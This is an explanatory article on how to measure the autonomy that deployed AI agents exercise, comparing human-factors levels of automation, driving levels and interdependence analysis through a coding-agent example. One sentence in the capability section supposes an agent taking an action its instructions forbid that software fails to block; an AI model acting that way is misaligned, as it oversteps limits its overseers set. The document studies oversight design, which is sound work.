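# Measuring how much autonomy deployed AI agents exercise

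## What does it mean for a deployed AI agent to exercise autonomy?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, searching the web or sending messages. Most current agents combine a large language model, which produces text, with ordinary software that carries out the actions specified in that text. People use agents to edit programs, sort email, answer customers and trade cryptocurrency, with close supervision, loose supervision or none. The autonomy that matters in these uses is the degree to which an agent chooses and acts without a person directing or approving what it does. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure it but have not settled on one.

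A developer asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to repair a program that crashes on start-up. Under the default settings, the agent proposes a command, runs it once the developer has read and approved it, and then proposes the next. A second developer gives the same agent the same instruction but has switched on full auto-approve, which lets it act without asking permission for each action. The agent reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and comes back when it has finished. The model is the same in both cases, and the repaired program may be too, but only the first developer approved each step. For this reason, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its agents, treats autonomy as a property of the deployment, meaning one particular use of an agent with its settings and its users. It describes autonomy as the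 joint product of model, user and software.

A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as one file edit or one web request. A turn is the work an agent does from when it starts until it stops, whether because it finished, had a question or was interrupted by the user. Orchestration code is the software around the model that passes it inputs, runs its tools and determines when a person can give input. It can affect an agent's autonomy as much as the model does. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, in which one parameter sets whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only about when to stop, or never. A developer can therefore remove human supervision from an agent by changing one word.

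*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, shows that the word "agent" has no standard definition. One definition it cites, from OpenAI, is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Because this definition requires independence, an assistant that waits for approval at every step would barely count, and a study that used it would leave out the least autonomous systems. Anthropic's definition, which is based on tools, suits measurement better because it doesn't specify how independent an agent must be.

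### Capability, permission and what happens in use

An agent's capability is what it can accomplish when someone tests it. Its granted autonomy is what its settings, permissions and instructions allow it to do without asking. Its exercised autonomy is the choices it makes and the actions it takes in a real deployment without a person directing or approving them.

Capability and permission are the easier pair to distinguish, and companies have practical reasons to do so. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme used at ExxonMobil that rates the two on separate scales. The scheme is modeled on the workplace, where an employee may be fully able to do a job and still have to ask first. Reviewers choose a permission level no higher than the agent's capability level, after weighing what could go wrong, whether anyone could reverse it and who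 would be responsible. A less capable agent can be given more freedom than a more capable one if its task is narrow enough.

*ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, treats capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its surroundings. A machine cleared to run by itself in a warehouse therefore has no clearance to do so in a care home, even though the machine has not changed. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, further distinguishes permission under law, contract and company policy from an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. Meeting either condition does not establish the other.

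An agent's capability and permissions don't show how much it did on its own in a given session. Suppose tests show that a coding agent can take a bug report, write the fix, check it and release it to customers without help. The company that deploys it lets it edit files and run tests freely but requires approval before any release. One afternoon the agent edits two files, then asks the developer which of two fixes they prefer. The developer picks one, takes over and runs the tests by hand. The agent was capable of the whole job and was granted autonomy for everything short of release, but it exercised that autonomy only in making two edits. A stronger model might not change this, and someone who read only the settings would overestimate how much the agent did alone. Exercised autonomy can also exceed granted autonomy, as when an agent takes an action that its instructions forbid but the software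 does not block.

### Three senses of the word

Military analysts faced a similar confusion over the word "autonomy" a decade ago. In the opening chapter of *Autonomous Systems* (Williams and Scharre, 2015), a volume published by NATO, the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that people use the word for three different things: the human's role in the task, the sophistication of the machine's decisions, and the kind of function the machine has taken over. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), adopted his three categories.

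The human's role is where the "loop" terms come from.

| Term | What the person does | A coding agent in that position |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Must approve before the machine goes on | Waits for a yes before each command |
| Human on the loop | Watches and can override | Runs on auto-approve while a developer follows along |
| Human out of the loop | Has no part once the system has started | Runs where nobody can step in |

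The second and third rows can have the same settings. Auto-approve removes the wait for approval, but a person is on the loop only if they are watching and able to stop the agent, which a settings file does not record. Definitions of these terms also vary. Boulanin and Verbruggen count a human as in the loop if the machine needs human input at some stage of the task. The OECD scale that Lassiter and Bent reproduce is stricter and requires the human to approve an action before the system proceeds with it. If an agent runs fifty commands and asks one question along the way, a human is in the loop under the first definition but not the second. Some systems also move between positions during a single job, which engineers call sliding autonomy.

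"Autonomous" can also describe how sophisticated a machine is, which is a separate matter. Engineers often call a trip wire or a toaster automatic, a programmable thermostat automated, and a thermostat that learns the household's habits autonomous. The boundaries are contested, and Boulanin and Verbruggen report that people find it hard in practice to tell which of the three labels fits a given machine. This sense of the word doesn't distinguish the two Claude Code deployments, since the same model makes the decisions in both.

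To illustrate the third sense, Scharre compares a landmine with a toaster. Both work by a simple mechanical switch and neither has a human in the loop once someone has set it, but their risks have almost nothing in common because their tasks differ. Autonomy can also vary by function within one machine, as when a self-driving car steers itself while a passenger picks the destination. Scharre concluded that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the function. SIPRI's survey followed that advice because autonomous navigation may worry nobody, while autonomous targeting worries many people. Describing a software agent by function, as in "edits files alone, asks before releasing", is likewise more informative than using any single word for the whole agent.

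Scharre insists that these dimensions vary independently. A thermostat in an empty house has no supervisor, very little sophistication and one small job, while a state-of-the-art language model on manual approval is highly sophisticated and closely supervised. The sense of autonomy an analyst chooses can change what gets counted. Boulanin and Verbruggen collected official definitions of an autonomous weapon. The American one covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, while the British one covers only systems that understand higher-level intent. A weapon that picks its targets by fixed rules meets the American definition but not the British one, so the two definitions would give different totals for the same arsenals.

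### Definitions in law and standards

Legislators and standards bodies have mostly defined autonomy in terms of human involvement. The EU AI Act covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, which it explains as having "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and capabilities to operate without human intervention (quoted in Cihon and colleagues). A system can have the capability without much independence in use, as Claude Code does when it is set to manual approval. The definition also doesn't include a unit, scale or threshold for "some degree".

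Guidance from 2005 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a little more specific. It reserves full autonomy for systems that should complete their mission "within a defined scope, without human intervention". It characterises lower levels by factors that include the complexity of the mission and the difficulty of the environment, but the quoted wording doesn't specify how to score these factors or weigh them against each other. An agent that does a hard task with frequent help could therefore rank above or below one that does an easy task with none.

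Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, a survey of eleven regulatory and policy texts, reject the idea that autonomy is a sliding scale. They argue that it arises from a change of structure, when a developer stops using a model to produce one answer and puts it in a loop where it reasons, acts, observes the result and repeats. They argue that a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older one in such a loop with permission to alter a database has a great deal. This is a good argument against judging autonomy by the strength of the model, but autonomy still varies by degree. Both Claude Code deployments run the same sort of loop, yet they differ enormously in what a person approves. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition of an agentic system also calls for "minimal human intervention", which is itself a matter of degree.

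### Terms for judging a measure

Researchers cannot measure exercised autonomy directly, so they rely on measurable proxies. The most obvious is running time, since an agent that works for forty minutes before stopping seems to exercise more autonomy than one that stops after forty seconds. Anthropic uses turn length in this way but calls it an imperfect proxy.

A proxy's quality depends on its validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure, and its reliability, which is whether repeated or independent measurements agree. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, systematic errors reduce validity and random errors reduce reliability. The distinction matters for large datasets because averaging over a million records shrinks random error but not systematic error.

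Strictly, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the instrument. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, takes this point from the psychologist Samuel Messick, along with two ways an interpretation can fail. Running time is a fine record of how long an agent ran, but interpreting it as a measure of autonomy can fail in both ways. The first is construct under-representation, where a measure leaves out part of what it should cover. Running time is the same for an agent that spends forty minutes executing an engineer's detailed plan and for one that spends forty minutes on a plan it devised itself. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where a score depends on something irrelevant. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly, so a forty-minute turn could shrink to about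 sixteen minutes with no change in who decided what.

Reliability is easier to check than validity. Cihon and colleagues had three researchers rate the code of ten agent applications and reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, which means the raters' agreement was 64 per cent of the way from chance to perfect. Agreement alone proves little about validity, because raters can agree on scores that don't measure autonomy.

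The result can also depend on the unit of analysis, the thing a study counts, which may be the tool call, the turn, the session (a whole sitting with the agent) or the deployment. Suppose a company has one agent that writes code and makes 190 tool calls a day, none of which anybody approves, and another that pays invoices and makes 10, all approved. The share of agent activity that goes ahead without approval is 95 per cent if the study counts tool calls, but 50 per cent if it counts deployments. If the company then removed the approval step for payments, which is surely the change an auditor would care about, the figure by tool call would rise only from 95 to 100 per cent, while the figure by deployment would double.

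The available data often determine the unit of analysis. Anthropic cannot reliably link the separate requests that outside customers send to its models, so it studies those customers' agents one tool call at a time. It acknowledges that this gives more weight to deployments with long chains of calls. For its own coding product, it can follow whole sessions. A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 of these sessions from about 235,000 people, and it counts a person who opens the tool ten times as ten sessions.

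### Who needs the measurement

Cihon and colleagues list assessing risk, designing oversight and assigning liability as reasons to measure autonomy, and these purposes require different measurements. Someone assessing risk before release has no usage data, so they need to know what the agent is capable of and what its tools and permissions would let it do. Someone designing oversight needs to know whether people read what they approve once the agent is running, how often they step in, and whether they could step in when it mattered.

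Liability depends on who granted the agent which permissions. Osmond and Jego describe a business that takes an openly available model from another company, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the provider who develops a system and the deployer who uses it, but Osmond and Jego find no clear rule in the Act for harm that emerges from such a combination. A court would want to see the permissions in force when the harm occurred and a log of which actions a person had approved.

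Governments and AI companies also want to know whether agents are moving into riskier work with less supervision over time. Tracking this requires a measure whose unit and scoring rules stay fixed while the products change, and information about who is using those products. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. New users use auto-approve less than experienced users do, so that many new users can lower average auto-approve use even if no individual user has become more cautious.

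## How did human-factors researchers turn automation into levels?

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines. Its researchers long treated a task as done either by a person or by a machine. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) traces one definition of automation, which begins "replacement of man by machine", to 1956. This division fits aircraft poorly, since a pilot may fly by hand for ten minutes and then leave the autopilot and flight computer in charge for hours. Levels of automation let researchers describe the arrangements between fully manual and fully automated work.

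### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

In the late 1970s, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were working on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Divers were close to the limits of depth and safety, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the work alone. At their laboratory, an operator could control a mechanical arm in a way that neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes well. The operator taught the arm to unscrew a nut by recording the steps of gripping, turning and pulling, then started the routine with a button. If the pull met resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the computer repeated the turn. The operator could take back control by pulling on the control stick.

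*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. The original table ran to three pages, and later writers usually condense it. The version below follows the condensed wording in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

| Level | Who generates options | Who selects | Whose approval the action needs | What the person learns |
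|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person's | No help from the computer |
| 2 | Computer, a full set | Person | Person's | All the options |
| 3 | Computer, a short list | Person | Person's | A few options |
| 4 | Computer, one suggestion | Person, who may ignore it | Person's | One option |
| 5 | Computer | Computer | Person's, before the computer acts | The plan, in advance |
| 6 | Computer | Computer | Nobody's, but the person has limited time to veto | The plan, in advance |
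| 7 | Computer | Computer | Nobody's | Always what it did |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | Nobody's | What it did, on request |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | Nobody's | What it did, if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | Nobody's | Nothing; the computer ignores the person |

Through level 4, the person makes the choice, but the computer increasingly finds and discards the options. At level 2, the operator sees every approach to the bolt that the computer found and may pick one it would have ranked last. At level 4, the computer suggests only one approach, and an operator who dislikes it has to think of another without help.

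At level 5 the computer also carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6 it announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the operator objects in time. If the operator has left the room, the work therefore waits at level 5 but proceeds at level 6.

From level 7 upwards on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer chooses and acts without waiting for anyone, and the levels differ in how much the operator finds out. A level 7 system and a level 9 system could take exactly the same actions, so the scale tracks more than one quantity. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, list five roles that the scale divides between person and computer: getting the options, selecting one, approving it, starting the action and telling the person about it.

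The original and condensed versions also differ, which matters when comparing scores from different studies. At level 1 of the condensed version, the computer gives no help at all. PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, keeps closer to the original, with the person doing the whole task "except for actual operation by machine". PetroWiki's wording suits a robot arm, which has to do the physical work even when a person makes every decision. In the 1978 scale, the computer also recommends a single option starting at level 3, and at level 10 it decides whether to do the job at all.

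### Four stages with a level for each

The model that psychologists Parasuraman and Wickens published with Sheridan in 2000 splits a task into four stages that roughly follow how a person handles information. In air traffic control, acquiring information includes tracking aircraft by radar, and analysing it includes projecting their paths to see whether any two will come too close. Selecting a decision means choosing a remedy, such as turning one aircraft, and carrying out the action means getting the instruction to the pilot. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a control centre could automate the tracking and projections almost completely and still leave the choice of remedy to a controller.

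Parasuraman and colleagues apply the ten-level list to the selection of decisions and actions. For the other stages, they describe a range from manual to automatic. Their example for the last stage is a photocopier, whose user can sort the copies by hand or let the machine sort, collate or staple them.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to give designers a basis for deciding what to automate and how far. A designer picks a provisional level for each stage and considers how it would affect the operators' workload, their understanding of the situation and their ability to do the job by hand, among other things. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, and revises the levels. In the model, automation changes people's work, so a designer can't assume that the tasks left to them will stay the same.

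### Coding an AI agent by the four stages

The same method can describe the two Claude Code deployments, one where the developer approves each edit or command and one set to auto-approve. Suppose both developers let the agent read files freely while it fixes the crashing program.

| Stage | Approval for each command | Auto-approve |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Agent opens the error log and the relevant files | Same |
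| Analysing it | Agent works out the likely cause of the crash | Same |
| Selecting a decision | Agent chooses an edit or a command | Same |
| Carrying out the action | Software runs it after the developer says yes | Software runs it at once and displays the result |

Auto-approve raises only the last stage, from level 5 to level 7 on the ten-level list. It skips level 6 because it doesn't give the developer a few seconds to veto a command before it runs. A developer who is watching can interrupt the agent, but a quick command may have finished by then.

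This result depends on treating approval as a condition for carrying out the action. Parasuraman and colleagues put approval on their scale for selecting decisions. A coder who followed them strictly would record the change at the third stage, not the fourth, since software executes the command in both deployments. Placing it at the fourth stage seems more informative, because the agent proposes the same repair either way and the setting determines whether the repair goes ahead without approval. But two careful coders could disagree, so a study that used the stages would need a written rule.

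The levels also depend on what the approval covers. An agent has to use a tool to open a file, so a developer who required approval for reading as well as editing would lower the level of the first stage too. Looking at the radar and instructing a pilot are clearly different things for an air traffic controller, but a coding agent often acts to find something out, as when it runs the broken program to see the error message.

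### Degree of automation

Because four levels are harder to compare than one, Wickens and other researchers combine them into a degree of automation, which rises when automation works at a higher level within a stage or extends to a later stage. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) builds on this idea with a model of tradeoffs, in which a higher degree of automation helps with routine work but can leave people less able to cope when the automation fails.

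Some comparisons are easy. An analyst can describe each deployment with four numbers, one per stage. If both coding deployments get an arbitrary 7 for the three stages where they match, the one with approvals is (7, 7, 7, 5) and the one on auto-approve is (7, 7, 7, 7). Auto-approve is higher at one stage and lower at none, so it has the higher degree of automation however the analyst weights the stages.

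A company might use two programs to look after its website. One collects error logs and diagnoses faults but leaves the remedy to an engineer, and might be scored (8, 8, 1, 1). The other only installs, every night, whatever update an engineer has chosen, and might be scored (1, 1, 1, 8). The first has high levels at two stages, while the second works at a later stage. The definition gives no rule for weighing level against stage, so an analyst who wants to rank the two programs has to supply one. The levels are also only ordinal, so the step from 5 to 6 may not be as large as the step from 6 to 7.

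### Endsley and Kaber's division of roles

Mica Endsley and David Kaber were concerned with operators who lose track of what an automated system is doing. They cited an airliner that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987. The crew relied on an automatic system to warn them if they had not set the wings correctly for take-off. The system failed, and the crew did not check for themselves. Endsley and Kaber thought that intermediate levels of automation might keep people involved enough to notice such problems.

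In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) used a simulated control task to test a scheme that divides work into four functions. Monitoring means scanning displays to see the state of the system. Generating means coming up with options, selecting means deciding on one, and implementing means carrying it out. A person, a computer or both together can perform each function.

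| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
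| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In batch processing, the person makes all the choices and the computer does all the implementing, much as an autopilot in heading mode holds the direction the pilot picks. Such a system fits level 1 of Sheridan and Verplank's original scale, where the machine carries out what the person has decided. It doesn't fit the condensed version, where the computer gives no help at level 1 and takes over the action only at level 5.

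Endsley and Kaber also divide the roles differently from the four-stage model. They put gathering information and much of interpreting it under monitoring, and they split decision-making into generating options and selecting one. Their table therefore distinguishes an agent that lists three possible repairs and lets the developer pick one from an agent that picks for itself, by showing who selects the repair. The scheme has no separate column for approving an action or for telling the person about it afterwards.

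In this scheme, moving up a level can return some work to the person. Between levels 3 and 4, the person takes back part of the implementing. Between levels 6 and 7, the computer takes over generating the options, but the person alone again selects among them. Four functions with three possible assignments each allow 81 combinations, and Endsley and Kaber named ten that they thought useful in fields such as air traffic control, piloting and advanced manufacturing. The order of the ten reflects a judgment about each combination as a whole.

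On Endsley and Kaber's scale, the coding agent with approvals fits best at level 6, because the agent proposes a command, the developer can accept it or ask for something else, and software carries it out. With auto-approve on and the developer watching, it fits level 9. If the developer goes home, the computer also takes over monitoring and the deployment reaches level 10, although no setting has changed. Switching on auto-approve moves the agent three levels on this scale and two on the condensed Sheridan–Verplank scale, but the size of a jump is meaningful only within its own scale.

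An earlier scheme, from Endsley and Esin Kiris in 1995, distinguishes the two settings more directly. Gawron describes its five levels: no automation, decision support, "consensual" artificial intelligence, "monitored" artificial intelligence and full automation. In the consensual mode the system decides and acts with the person's agreement, while in the monitored mode the person can only veto. Claude Code is consensual when it runs with approvals, and close to monitored when it runs on auto-approve while a developer watches.

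### Driving levels

The best-known levels today are those for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes them as J3016, and the US road-safety regulator has adopted them. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) lists them as 0 (no driving automation), 1 (driver assistance), 2 (partial automation), 3 (conditional automation), 4 (high automation) and 5 (full automation).

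J3016 starts from the driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to other traffic. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, while the driver supervises and must step in immediately when safety requires it. At Level 3 the system also watches the road, so it performs the whole driving task while engaged.

The top three levels in J3016 differ in who must respond when the system fails or reaches its limits. J3016 calls this part of the job the fallback, and the older scales leave it out. A Level 3 system may ask the person to take over, and that person must be ready to respond. A Level 4 system has to deal with the situation itself, for instance by pulling over and stopping, even if everyone in the car is asleep. Two cars could therefore drive identically for a thousand miles and still belong at different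 levels because of what would happen if a sensor broke.

Levels 4 and 5 differ in where the system works. Under J3016, manufacturers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a feature is meant to function, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. A driverless taxi confined to one mapped city is at Level 4 however well it drives there. A Level 5 system must be able to drive wherever and whenever a competent human driver could. One car can have several features at different levels, so levels apply to each feature in its conditions rather than to the whole car.

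Neither the Sheridan–Verplank scale nor the four-stage coding would record where Claude Code is working or what happens when it fails. Auto-approve might be reasonable on a disposable copy of a program and reckless on a live customer database, yet the stages would be the same in both cases. Adding J3016's fallback would require knowing whether the agent, when a repair goes wrong halfway through, restores the old files itself or stops and leaves the developer with a broken program.

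### What the schemes were for

Sheridan and Verplank used their levels to lay out the choices open to designers of undersea systems. Canellas and Haga quote Sheridan's later remark that levels of automation were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". Parasuraman and colleagues came closer to giving advice, with a procedure for choosing a level at each stage. Both schemes describe arrangements a designer could choose, but neither includes a method for observing which arrangement people end up with.

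Endsley and Kaber, and later Wickens, wanted to predict how well operators would perform. In their experiments, they fixed the level of automation in advance and measured its effects. Kaber and Endsley had thirty university students eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen while the computer took on different roles, and recorded how many boxes the students dealt with and how well they understood what was happening. Someone studying deployed AI agents must instead work out the level from what people and agents do.

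In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) arranges design methods by stage of a system's life, from first concept to disposal, and puts the Endsley–Kaber levels in the concept phase. For systems already in operation, he recommends observing how people and machines divide tasks as circumstances change.

J3016 classifies driving features so that engineers, manufacturers and regulators can talk about them clearly. Canellas and Haga quote its wording that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect what the manufacturer intended. A Level 2 car therefore stays at Level 2 even when its driver watches a film instead of doing the supervision the definition requires. The four-stage coding of Claude Code has the same limitation. Two deployments on auto-approve would be coded identically even if one developer interrupted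 the agent twenty times in an afternoon and the other never looked at the screen.

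## What is wrong with levels of automation, and what can be said for them?

The US armed services used levels to plan the development of drones and other unmanned vehicles. Their roadmaps listed the functions a computer would need to reach each level. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended abandoning levels. In a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, human-factors researchers argued over whether to keep them. Most of the critics wanted better advice for designers, so their objections don't always count against levels as a measure.

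### One level for many functions

A drone's computer may do nearly all of the navigating between waypoints while an operator interprets the pictures from its camera and a commander decides where to send it. The Defense Science Board concluded that such a system can be at more than one level of automation at the same time. The division of work can also change during a mission, for instance if the operator takes over the controls to land.

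The Board thought planners had misread Sheridan. His levels were terms for describing how a person and a machine interact at a given time in a mission, but planners used them to grade whole vehicles. The Board blamed this misreading for brittle designs that needed extra staff, because developers pursued sophisticated computer functions without working out what the operators would still have to do.

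The Board proposed examining each design from three angles: who in the chain of command the automation helps, how the division of work changes over a mission, and what trade-offs the automation involves. For example, an algorithm that gives the best results in expected conditions may handle surprises badly. The framework produces design questions rather than scores, so it can't be used to determine whether one system is more autonomous than another.

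*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) took up the Board's critique and added that autonomy has at least two dimensions. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. The early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. They could have done more by themselves, but NASA had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage them because the consequences of a mistake would have been so serious. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, which means giving a machine more freedom than it can handle. The two dimensions are close to capability and granted autonomy. A scale that mixes them could give the same middling score to a capable rover with little freedom and a poor one with a lot.

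Researchers can meet much of this objection by coding each function separately, as Parasuraman and colleagues did with their four stages. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, their contribution to the 2018 exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning warn that this risks producing descriptions of unique arrangements instead of general predictions that designers can use. That would be a loss for designers, but it matters much less to someone who wants an accurate record of what a deployed agent did.

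Coding by function still leaves out how people and machines depend on each other. Canellas and Haga make this point about Level 2 cars, which steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises. The driver is left with whatever the machine can't do, and defining the level this way assumes that a person can handle those remaining tasks together. Research going back to the 1950s suggests otherwise, because people are bad at watching a machine for long periods.

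### Interdependence analysis

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents an alternative that starts from these dependencies. In its interdependence analysis, the analyst breaks a job into tasks and subtasks and lists the capacities each requires, such as spotting an obstacle or knowing which route is safe. The analyst then considers each team member, human or machine, as the performer, with the others in support.

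The performer gets one of four ratings for each capacity: can do it all, can do it but not with complete reliability, can contribute but needs help, or cannot do it. The supporter's rating shows whether their help could make the work more efficient, could make it more reliable, is required, or is not possible. Together, the ratings show where one party must rely on the other and where it would only benefit from doing so. For each dependency they decide to support, the designers work out what the parties need to observe and predict about each other, and what they need to be able to direct.

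An analysis of Claude Code repairing the crashing program might include these rows:

| Capacity needed | Agent as performer | Developer in support | What the design should provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the faulty line | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable | The agent shows the line and the error it causes |
| Knowing whether customers rely on the old behaviour | Can contribute but needs help | Required | The agent asks before changing that behaviour |
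| Running two thousand tests | Can do it all | Cannot help | The developer can see the results and stop the run |

If the developer has to approve every command, all three rows are at level 5 on the condensed Sheridan–Verplank scale. An analyst who counted approvals would treat those in the second and third rows as equal, even though the approval in the second row supplies knowledge that the agent lacks and the one in the third only causes a delay.

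The method also has limits as a measure. Its ratings describe what each party could do, as judged by whoever fills in the table, not what happened in a given session. Kaber notes that it requires data on the agents' capabilities and a planned workflow. A drone team may have such a plan, but people use a general-purpose coding agent for thousands of jobs, most of which nobody planned. The method is more useful for suggesting what to record, such as whether a developer could see what the agent was doing and redirect it.

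### Discrete steps and a changing division of work

Kaber, who had helped devise one of the ten-level scales, opened the 2018 exchange with a paper on what such frameworks assume. Two of the disputed assumptions were that automation comes in separate steps and that the division of work stays the same. In Kaber's later summary of the exchange, Miller accepts that sorting a complicated interaction into levels can reveal some causal links between automation and human performance, but objects that it loses details designers need. Naikar objects that levels describe who does each task and omit who else could do it. People and machines with overlapping abilities may swap tasks as conditions change.

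Kaber wanted to keep levels of automation but describe them more fully. He used the SAE driving levels as an example. The description of each level would include how well drivers perform, how hard they work and how well they understand the situation, both in normal driving and when something goes wrong.

A single fixed level misdescribes many sessions with a coding agent. A developer might approve every command for the first half-hour, switch on auto-approve once the agent seems to be on the right track, and then write the last fix by hand. The natural remedy is to assign levels to shorter periods. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, sets a level for each function and lets it change over time. A study of AI agents could go further and assign a level to every tool call.

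Averages could then mislead researchers. Suppose a session has 100 tool calls at level 5, where the developer approves the action first, and 100 at level 7, where the agent acts and then reports. The average is level 6, where the computer gives the person a limited time to veto an action, but none of the 200 calls worked that way. It would be more accurate to report that half the calls went ahead without approval.

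The complaint that levels are discrete is weaker when the levels correspond to discrete differences in behavior. For example, an agent either waits for approval before it runs a command or doesn't. The Defense Science Board describes autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to high-level oversight, which may still be true of a whole system.

Levels that depend on how closely somebody is watching are harder to apply. In *Enough Fluff*, a paper from the US Federal Aviation Administration, Kaliardos (2022) examines the agency's own categories for future air taxis. A human "on the loop" actively monitors the aircraft and can take full control, while a human "over the loop" monitors passively until the automation calls for help. Kaliardos finds no clear boundary between active and passive monitoring, and says both categories sound like descriptions of aircraft already in service. Two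 researchers coding the same flight could easily disagree about which category applies, but they would be much less likely to disagree about whether the software asked for approval.

### Do levels predict how people perform?

Many human-factors researchers valued levels because they seemed to predict how automation affects people. The best-known prediction, from Wickens's model, is that more automation improves routine performance but makes recovery from failures worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. More automation should also reduce workload but weaken situation awareness, people's grasp of what is going on. This weaker awareness partly explains why people cope worse when automation fails.

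Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, tested this by pooling 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation on the same task. All of them measured routine performance, and each also measured performance after the automation unexpectedly failed, situation awareness before the failure, or both. Some also measured workload. As predicted, routine performance improved and workload fell as the degree of automation rose, while situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse.

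The analysis used rank correlations. The researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and compared that ranking with the ranking of the results. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings match, −1 that they are reversed, and 0 that they are unrelated. This is a sensible way to combine experiments with different tasks and scales, but it shows only how consistently an outcome rises or falls, not by how much.

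Jamieson and Skraaning objected to the people and tasks in the experiments. Only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students, and in one of those four, military personnel did tasks outside their expertise. With more automation, routine performance got worse in one of the four (a correlation of −0.82), improved in another (a correlation of 1) and showed no relation in the other two. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found a relation. The findings of no relation are weak evidence, because the ranking depended on statistically significant differences and a small experiment can miss a real one. Still, they give control-room designers little reason to trust the prediction.

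Jamieson and Skraaning's talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) recounts their two decades of running experiments in realistic simulators. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from a simple laboratory task may not carry over at all. They also report that engineers had lost patience with levels. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect who had been reviewing two of the scales asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes. One room of drilling engineers is a small sample, but the scales were supposed to help them.

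Kaber acknowledged that the experiments had given conflicting results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he still defended levels of automation because they are handy and because researchers had nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts poorly isn't very handy, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. Their second point seems right, since a designer who follows a bad prediction may do worse than one who knows that no good prediction exists.

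Wickens defended stages and levels in the same exchange. He argued that researchers could address some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of the tradeoff model and elaborating others. In Kaber's summary, these changes are needed to account for discontinuities in how people respond as automation increases. Endsley took a middle position. She still found levels useful but proposed a broader model in which the level is one of several variables, along with others such as interface design.

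### The nuclear simulator test

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the lumberjack effect on expert operators in a full-scope nuclear power simulator. The operators ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. During the scenarios, a valve failed to close. The operators did not handle the fault significantly worse with more automation, and their situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

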